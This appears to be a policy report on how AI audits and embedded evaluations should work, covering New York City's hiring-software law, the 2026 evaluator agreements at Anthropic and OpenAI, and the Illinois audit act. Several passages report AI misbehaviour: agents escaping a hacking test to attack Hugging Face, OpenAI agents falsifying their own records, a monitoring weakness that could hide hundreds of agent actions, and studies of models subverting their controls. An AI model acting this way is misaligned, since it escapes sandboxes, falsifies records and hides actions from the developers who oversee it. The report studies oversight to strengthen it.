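"The head of engineering will connect the coding tool to the monitoring system by 31 March. Until then, nobody may use the tool on training code. In April the auditor will randomly select 3,000 of the tool's sessions and run 50 of its own. If monitoring misses any of them, the company will switch the tool off until the auditor confirms that the problem is fixed."

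The named person must control the tool and its budget. A company may prefer to name someone on the safety team, but that person can only ask the engineers for help. The temporary restriction is needed because the fault stays dangerous until it is repaired. The auditor runs some sessions itself because the company's list may leave out the sessions that bypassed monitoring.

| Step | Who can insist on it without a law | When that is likely to fail |
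|---|---|---|
| Name a responsible executive | The board | The executive is a founder who controls the board |
| Set a deadline | The board, or a large customer through its contract | The repair would delay a launch the board also wants |
| Let an outsider check the repair | Customers or insurers that ask for proof | The company refuses access or drops the auditor |
| Impose a consequence for failure | The board can cut pay, customers can leave, insurers can refuse cover | The fault mainly endangers other people |

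A board can usually name an executive to fix a problem and set a deadline without a legal requirement, because it knows who runs what and how long repairs take. The follow-up check that the problem was fixed, and the consequence if it wasn't, need legal force because they matter most when the company has stopped cooperating. The company should still be able to reject a recommendation it thinks is wrong, but for a material finding it should have to send its reasons to the regulator, which would decide whether the recommendation stands.

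Customers can press companies to fix problems by acting together. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, 28 large retailers formed an alliance that inspected the roughly 700 garment factories supplying them. Factories that didn't make repairs lost the retailers' business. An AI company's customers are harder to organise, and a business that has built its software around one model may not be able to switch quickly. A government department with a large contract can more easily demand fixes.

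An example from New York City provides some evidence that follow-up checks are useful. The Equal Employment Practices Commission, a city agency, disagreed with two recommendations from an audit by the city's Comptroller and did not respond to a third. When the Comptroller checked again in 2025, the agency had carried out all three. Its reply had been a poor guide to what it would do, and a company could likewise promise a repair and then not make it.

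The follow-up went worse at the 47th Street Business Improvement District, which had not carried out every recommendation and had developed new problems. The New York City Comptroller called for the city to withhold funds, which gave the district a financial reason to respond. The district later signed a contract with the city for the first time since 2019. This is the Comptroller's own account of the office's success, and a signed contract doesn't prove the district is now well run.

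### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but leaves out most of these steps. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. But National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's own guidance, they don't have to act on the results.

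The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers to point out any omissions.

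| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The study can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

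An employer without a published audit might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It might also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. Some employers may have published an audit that the students couldn't find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders could not check whether they were right.

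The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

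For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 116, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Many of the audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. Most reported no ratio below 0.8, but including those applicants could often have changed that.

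The law may have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City, and they think the law has made other employers examine their tools more closely. But they say nobody can tell whether discrimination has gone up or down.

A frontier AI law can avoid null compliance by making it a violation to file nothing. Every developer above a threshold that outsiders can observe, such as a set level of revenue, would file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. The regulator would publish all filings in one register and could punish developers for false explanations. Wright and colleagues similarly recommend giving employers less discretion and putting all audits in a common repository.

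### The regulator's part in the failure

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

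The department relied mainly on complaints, which is a weak method when applicants don't know how software affected their chances. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer itself. They add that the department rarely took action against employers and did not check afterward whether they had fixed the problems.

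It is unclear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues believed the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt say the law allows such investigations and the department rarely conducted them. An audit law should state whether the enforcing agency can investigate without a complaint.

The department agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a poor defence, because the department had found only one problem where another team found 17.

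The department has since become much tougher under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. The settlement requires DoorDash to set up a monitoring system that lets workers send information about their trips directly to the department. This is a good model for follow-up because the regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's account of what it has fixed. In another case, the department sued a chief executive personally. However, WilmerHale lists no fine under Local Law 144, so it isn't known whether the new approach will be applied to hiring software.

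### Comparing the fine with the price of an audit

An employer that thinks only about money will compare the price of an audit with the average cost of going without one:

expected fine = chance of being caught × days charged × fine per day

The law makes each day of unlawful use a separate violation (New York City, 2021). The city's penalty schedule sets fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one (New York City, 2022). The higher fines apply to employers that the city has already penalised for the same violation within two years. A first-time offender could therefore argue that it owes only $375 a day in its first case. Wright and colleagues' theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year assumes a fine of $1,500 for all 365 days.

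*How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) puts a basic audit of one tool at $1,500 to $2,000, and complex work by large firms in the low to middle five figures. Langley's company sells these audits, so the prices are only a rough guide. The table uses assumed values of $2,000 for a simple audit, $30,000 for a complex one, and a 1% chance each year that the city catches an employer without an audit.

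| What the city charges | Fine if caught | Expected fine | Chance of being caught at which a $2,000 audit pays | Same, for a $30,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day at $375 | $375 | $4 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 30 days at $375 | $11,250 | $113 | 18% | Never pays |
| 365 days at $375 | $136,875 | $1,369 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 365 days at $1,500 | $547,500 | $5,475 | 0.4% | 5.5% |

At a 1% chance of being caught, even the cheap audit is worth buying only if the city charges the highest fine for the whole year. Many employers obey the law without doing this calculation, which also omits the separate fines for failing to notify applicants. But it omits the risk of publishing a bad result too. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. If publishing a low ratio brought a 5% chance of a similar settlement, that would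 add $18,250 to the expected cost of the audit. Even with a fine of $375 for every day of the year, the cheap audit would then pay for itself only if the chance of being caught were at least about 15%.

A frontier developer cares less about what an audit costs than about what it costs to fix the problems the audit finds. If a repair would delay a launch by a month and reduce profit by $100 million, a $1 million fine would not persuade the company to make it, even if the company were certain to pay the fine. Lawmakers could set fines as a share of revenue, or let the regulator suspend the affected model or tool until the auditor confirms the repair. Suspension is often better, because the company then gains nothing by putting off the repair. But regulators hesitate to use such a severe penalty. Gujarat's pollution regulator, for example, was reluctant to use it on any but the dirtiest plants.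 Regulators therefore also need milder options, such as a daily fine that rises after each missed deadline.

### The factory that passed

An audit can also make people less safe by giving them false reassurance. In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A local subcontractor had carried out the inspection. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

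A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. No inspector could have predicted that, but working exits would have saved lives whatever the cause.

The certificate let foreign clothing brands assume that someone had already checked, so they had less reason to send their own inspectors or ask about fire exits. The passing result also meant that the owners weren't told to repair anything. The disaster shows that a bad audit can be worse than none if other people stop checking because of it, though one case doesn't show how often audits mislead people. Nobody knows whether the brands would have looked more closely without the certificate.

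After a clean audit, a frontier company's customers could skip their own tests, and its managers could use the result to dismiss an engineer's concerns. To reduce these risks, the auditor should issue a dated statement of what it checked and which repairs are unfinished, rather than a general certificate of safety. If the company missed a repair deadline, the auditor would have to withdraw the statement and tell everyone who had received it.

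### Legal protection for companies that pass

Some companies may accept audits more readily if passing one protects them from lawsuits, a possibility raised by California's SB 813. Without protection, a company that volunteers for an audit may be worse off in court than a rival that refuses. Wright and colleagues describe this problem in New York, where an employer that published an audit could face a discrimination case and had no federal rule to protect it. Protection would also give careful companies some certainty about what the law expects.

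But this protection is worth more to careless companies than to careful ones. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage to other people, and passing an audit halves what the company has to pay them. A careful company with a 1% chance of such an accident each year saves $5 million a year on average, while a careless one with a 10% chance saves $50 million. The careless company could pay a lenient auditor $10 million, ten times the fee in the earlier example, and still come out $40 million ahead. After an accident, the victims would lose half their compensation, although they had no say in choosing the auditor.

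Connecticut takes a more cautious approach to hiring software. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that under the state's SB5, using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim, but evidence of anti-bias testing may be considered. A judge can therefore give a thorough test more weight than a weak one, so a certificate from a lenient auditor is much less useful, unless judges defer to it as they did to the procedures Edelman studied.

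If lawmakers want to offer more than this, they could tell courts to presume that an audited company took reasonable care, and let victims prove otherwise. The presumption should cover only what the auditor tested. The company should lose it if it withholds evidence, misses a repair deadline or makes a major change to the system without a new review. The presumption should also apply only if someone other than the company chose the auditor, because this protection makes a lenient auditor much more valuable to the company.

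### When penalties encourage concealment

Critics of tough penalties warn that companies will hide their problems from auditors, and they have a point. Suppose a fault brings a $10 million fine whether the company admits it or an auditor finds it, and the auditor has a 20% chance of finding it if the company hides it. Admitting the fault costs $10 million, while hiding it costs $2 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide it.

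Abolishing the fine would remove the reason to hide the fault, but also much of the reason to prevent it. It would be better to penalize admission less than concealment. If a company that promptly admits and repairs a fault pays only $1 million, admitting it becomes cheaper than hiding it. Adding a $40 million penalty for deliberate concealment would raise the average cost of hiding to $10 million. Similarly, American pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

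The discount should not cover faults the company knew about and did not fix. In the fictional case, a manager put off the repair until after a launch, so the company should not get the lowest fine for admitting this to the auditor in the eleventh week.

A company can also avoid having to admit faults by never looking for them. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance and think Local Law 144 encourages it, because an employer that never commissions an audit has no damaging numbers to publish. An audit law should therefore require specific tests and treat a missing test as a violation in itself.

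### Protecting staff who speak to auditors

All of these incentives work only if the auditor has a real chance of discovering what the company is hiding, and employees often know what that is. If their help raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 40%, the average cost of hiding a fault would double without any increase in fines.

US employment law offers a partial model for protecting staff who talk to auditors. It protects workers from retaliation when they report discrimination or take part in an investigation of it, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains. A private auditor's review might not count as an investigation under such a law, so an audit law should explicitly protect conversations with the auditor. It should also cover contractors and former staff, and override any confidentiality agreement that would stop people from answering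 the auditor's questions.

If a company dismisses or demotes someone within a year of their speaking to the auditor, the law should also require it to prove that it would have done so anyway. A company that wants to punish an employee can nearly always find another reason, and OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge that reason. A tribunal should be able to restore the person's pay quickly, since few people can afford to wait years for a verdict.

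Whistleblower protection should cover giving relevant information to the auditor, or to the regulator if the auditor ignores it, but not passing a model's weights to a rival. It would not protect staff from subtler punishment, such as dull assignments or a lukewarm reference.

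## Judging the voluntary arrangements of 2026

Companies can agree to many of the terms in the earlier sections without a law requiring them to. In the autumn of 2026, six companies signed a joint promise of outside review, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, later made detailed agreements with evaluators. A drafter can learn from these agreements which terms companies will accept voluntarily and which they withhold.

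### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with the same pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the promised access covers training, evaluation and deployment. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the pledges did not specify who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

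"Employee-like" access can mean several things, since even engineers at a large company can't open every file. But they can search shared documents, read colleagues' messages in group channels, and ask questions without getting approval first. An auditor needs this freedom because it can only request documents it knows exist.

OpenAI soon published principles that were narrower in this respect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to control their findings, but wanted the company and the assessor to agree on scope and access before testing. An assessor with a fixed scope who notices something odd may have to negotiate before looking into it, while an employee can often do so right away.

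### The open letter and the White House accord

Six days after the pledges, researchers and evaluators published their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people eventually signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It has five conditions:

- *Independence.* No frontier company owns or governs the evaluator or has other significant business with it, and no payment or other reward depends on the findings.
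- *Different viewpoints.* Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree, with each other or with its staff.
- *Transparency.* Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak to the board directly. Redaction has a time limit and may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
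- *Protection from retaliation.* This covers lawsuits and funding, so that an evaluator can afford to be unflattering.
- *Access.* Evaluators see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one.

These five conditions deal well with everything up to publication, but a company could meet them all and then ignore the findings. The signatories call the list incomplete.

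President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It is one page long and, according to National Law Review, has four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure the company addresses the problems.

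The board committee comes closer to a duty to act than anything else in the September promises. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious fault, and it has no penalties or supervising agency. It also doesn't define "independent auditor" or require anyone to publish a report. A company could therefore comply by paying a business partner to spend a week checking a few controls and sending the results to its own directors. Desai similarly warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with reviews of very different rigour.

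The accord may be more useful as a starting point for legislation. Its signatories accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a lawmaker could hold them to that. A bill based on the accord would still need rules on independence, access and publication, and the open letter is a good source for them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters reports that it is developing three tiers of access:

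| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can challenge redactions in public but must not reveal what Anthropic removed.

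METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The open letter also makes an exception for customer data. Architecture is a valuable trade secret and usually has little to do with whether a company kept its promises, although it could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The exception for privileged information could matter more, because lawyers often lead the investigation after a serious incident. METR might then be unable to see their account of what went wrong, though it would still have the company's internal records.

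 Their account of what went wrong could then be off limits, though METR would still have the company's internal records to work from.

Anthropic also decides each evaluator's tier, which gives it a new kind of influence. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Nothing suggests that the decision depends on a favourable review. But SecureBio will know that Anthropic reads the review before deciding, and the open letter rules out any reward that depends on findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost".

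SecureBio's place in the tier that requires approval to publish is also odd. Anthropic has said it wants approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rules, which give it control of its write-up. A published rule for promotion, such as automatic entry to the second tier after one completed review, would remove most of the problem.

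Anthropic's other partner, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business and will work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. However well Faculty does the work, it fails the letter's first condition because Accenture has other business with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization has a different task and works under different terms.

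Apollo has the most clearly defined job. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The design is good because each claim could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, as Mother Jones reports.

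METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample transcripts, monitoring records and versions of the model saved during the run, and can set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, and haven't settled its scope, according to thezvi.

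Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is worth doing because such tests can easily mislead. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the test's specific settings. Transluce will have six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and decides on any request for more access. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

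Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal kept Goodfire independently owned, but helping a company improve its training is a different job from auditing it.

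The agreements are a real increase in effort. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks. The METR and Redwood exercise on OpenAI's monitoring system last summer took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks.

The terms are weaker on staff interviews. If Apollo can't independently establish what an employee says, it can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls attestation. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning in a meeting, and nobody took notes. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, readers won't know whether the story was false or merely embarrassing. A better rule would let Apollo publish a claim that several employees made separately, as long as it identifies the evidence as testimony.

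### The terms side by side

The table compares the four sets of terms on the questions from the earlier sections.

| Question | Open letter | White House accord | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope? | Evaluators choose their methods; scope covers systems, incidents and company practices | The company, within a general duty to check its controls | Anthropic says established evaluators control their methods and criteria | The parties agree it in advance; METR got less than it proposed |
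| Who pays? | Anyone, if payment doesn't depend on findings and funding is secure | Left open | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; the other two arrangements are unclear |
| What access? | Like that of senior risk staff | Left open | Like that of risk staff, with three exceptions | Selected models, records and staff |
| Who controls publication? | The evaluator, with limited redactions | Left open | METR, with narrow redactions it can challenge | The assessors, with wider redactions whose effect they can explain |
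| Who can leave? | Left open, but no retaliation for findings | Any company, without penalty | No announced fixed term | Transluce's and Apollo's pilots end after six weeks and four months |
| Who must act? | Nobody | A board committee, without a deadline or penalty | No announced duty | No announced duty; a board committee receives Transluce's full findings |

METR can refuse payment because it has other funding. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies still provide it with access and credits for running their models. A smaller evaluator might not be able to work unpaid, and none of these arrangements creates a common fund that would make that possible.

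The July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the terms. Suppose agents at one of the companies again escape from a test of their hacking skills. At Anthropic, METR's staff would have a good chance of learning about the escape from internal systems, and Anthropic could not veto a finding about an incident.

At OpenAI, it is much less certain that an outside assessor would find the fault. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, although METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face incident as an example. Transluce will look at the quality of alignment tests, and Goodfire at what happens inside models during training. Apollo is the most likely to notice the fault because it will look for subversion during internal use, but a hacking test may not count as internal use. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI's test environments are properly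 sealed. At either company, an outsider who found the fault could not make the company fix it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessments should cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. OpenAI's agreements concentrate on alignment. Coverage of monitoring depends partly on a second METR assessment that may not happen, and no assessor focuses mainly on permissions and security.

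### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

Many AI safety researchers think it has not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages matter because people often mention a problem to colleagues long before they write a formal report about it. thezvi adds that none of the four groups was assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

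Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral observer. Different terms can be reasonable, since an assessor studying a training run needs different records from one studying tests. The objection to OpenAI's final say is stronger, because that final say covers staff, access and redactions.

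The assessors do not claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential. Several signatories of the open letter work for the assessors, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers accepted narrower terms two months later, which suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power. The assessors may also have judged, sensibly, that limited access was better than none.

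Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that a longer assessment should follow in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details.

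The lack of standards can't fully explain the November terms, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier under the same conditions. OpenAI may have had better reasons for caution. It had just found that its agents could break into outside systems, and four groups are harder to supervise than one. But the terms don't meet the pledge on any ordinary reading of "employee-like access".

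The assessments come closer to meeting the White House accord. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that they support its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". A company that has made several promises can choose to be judged by the easiest one. To prevent this, a drafter who turns a pledge into a contract should replace "employee-like" with a list of specific rights, such as searching internal documents, reading the main staff channels and speaking to any employee alone.

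### The three dismissals

In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

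Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something relevant to safety, in which case the disagreement is over whether the rule should have applied. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to them was part of his job. He could still have broken the rules in what he shared, and outsiders can't tell whether he did without knowing what he shared and what the company had authorised.

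In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Balesni also recalls seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. After his dismissal, he wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. His account of their fear is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company, but such fear could discourage people from talking to assessors even if it is unfounded.

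OpenAI's list of pre-approved staff may give the people on it some protection, since they know they are allowed to talk, but it gives everyone else more reason to stay silent. The agreements would work better if they stated what any employee may tell an assessor, so that staff didn't have to guess and OpenAI couldn't decide afterwards what was allowed.

### What the evaluators have published

The METR and Redwood report on OpenAI's monitoring system came out on 22 October, after Altman's pledge, but the work was done between 21 July and 11 August, so it shows what OpenAI allowed before the pledge. According to Reuters, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. Apollo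 and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affect their conclusions, a clear improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood could not.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one of the chapter on misalignment on 20 October and one of the chapter on automated research on 5 November. The second found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, which is the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can publish something unwelcome. But work on that review took about 11 weeks, so if it continued until publication, it began around 20 August, before Amodei's pledge and well before the October terms. The new terms may have made the finding easier to publish, but they can't fully explain METR's access to the evidence.

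OpenAI's four agreements had produced no known report by late November. Transluce's six-week period runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month period will end later. Transluce's report should give the first detailed account of how OpenAI applies the terms, because it will list the requests OpenAI refused.

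## Judging the audit laws

A company can withdraw from the voluntary arrangements of 2026, or accept weaker terms next time, but it can't opt out of a statute. Illinois requires an annual audit. California and New York require disclosure but not an audit, and California has also begun to regulate auditors. A bill in Congress would add government-licensed verifiers, and the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so for now anyone judging the American laws has to read the clauses and work out what would happen under them if there were a real fault.

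### The Illinois act, clause by clause

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement starts a year later. The table follows the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the version that left the Senate, so the signed act may differ in some details.

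| Clause | What the text requires | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year that train a model using over 10²⁶ operations | Clear, but misses a well-funded start-up with few sales |
| Audit question | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, public reports and truthful statements | Weak, because the developer writes the framework |
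| Competence | Experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, and use of "generally accepted auditing standards" | Open, because frontier AI has no such standards yet |
| Conflicts | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and payment doesn't depend on the result | Weak |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents | Strong on documents, open on staff and live systems |
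| Report | Material deviations and the reasons for them, recommendations, internal controls, methods, conflicts, and the lead auditor's signature | Strong |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receipt | Strong on speed, weak on redactions |
| Reports to the state | The redacted audit report, and a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | Strong on internal use, weak on the audit |
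| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Weak |
| Repairs | Nothing | Missing |
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies | Late, with no deadline for finishing the audit |

The coverage clause avoids much of the trouble New York City had with Local Law 144, under which employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. From 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then check whether a company on the list has published an audit.

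#### The company's own promises as the standard

Suppose the fictional company from the earlier sections is audited under the Illinois act. It promised to monitor every session of its AI agents, but for 11 weeks it missed 12% of them, and a manager put off the repair until after a launch. The act doesn't define "substantially complied", so one auditor could find that the company did so because it monitored the other 88%, while another could find that it didn't, because a manager knew about the breach and let it continue. The act requires the auditor to describe and explain material deviations, so the fault should appear in the report either way, though someone who reads only the overall conclusion may miss it.

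The company could have avoided the finding by not promising to monitor all its agents, because the auditor would then have had no deviation to report. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and internal use, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one.

A company can also change a promise in its framework that it is about to break. It has to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making the change. It could therefore weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 2 March and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. An auditor would have to accept that the release followed the framework. Lawmakers could prevent this by making changes take effect only 30 days after publication.

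The audit also leaves out some of the act's most useful duties, including the duty to report serious incidents to the state. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks and public statements, and the reporting duty is in a different section. The framework has to describe how the company responds to incidents, so the auditor will look at that procedure, but the auditor is not required to check whether the company reported the incidents it had.

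The July attack on Hugging Face might not count as a reportable incident in Illinois. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the act defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack could qualify if a model deceived its developer to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents did falsify their own records, but OpenAI would be the first to decide whether that met this standard.

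#### The auditor's position

The company chooses the auditor and pays it. The conflict clause clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the company. It is less clear whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, or consulting fees like those Enron paid Arthur Andersen, would count as a "financial interest". The clause sets no cooling-off period or limit on how many years the same auditor can stay, and it doesn't stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design. The report has to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work, so readers would at least learn about some of these ties.

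The act's access provision covers "materials", which plainly includes documents and probably includes logs. A company could argue that it doesn't include interviews or tests on a live model. The company may also restrict note-taking and copying for security reasons. An auditor who has to judge 3,000 agent sessions without taking notes will struggle to count the violations, let alone show anyone else how it counted them. The auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but it doesn't have to list what the company refused to provide.

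The act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor. An engineer who wants to tell the auditor about the monitoring gap would have to rely on other laws for protection, or take the complaint to the state instead.

#### After the report arrives

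The company makes its own redactions. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. No one arbitrates disputes over redactions, and the act gives the auditor no right to object in public.

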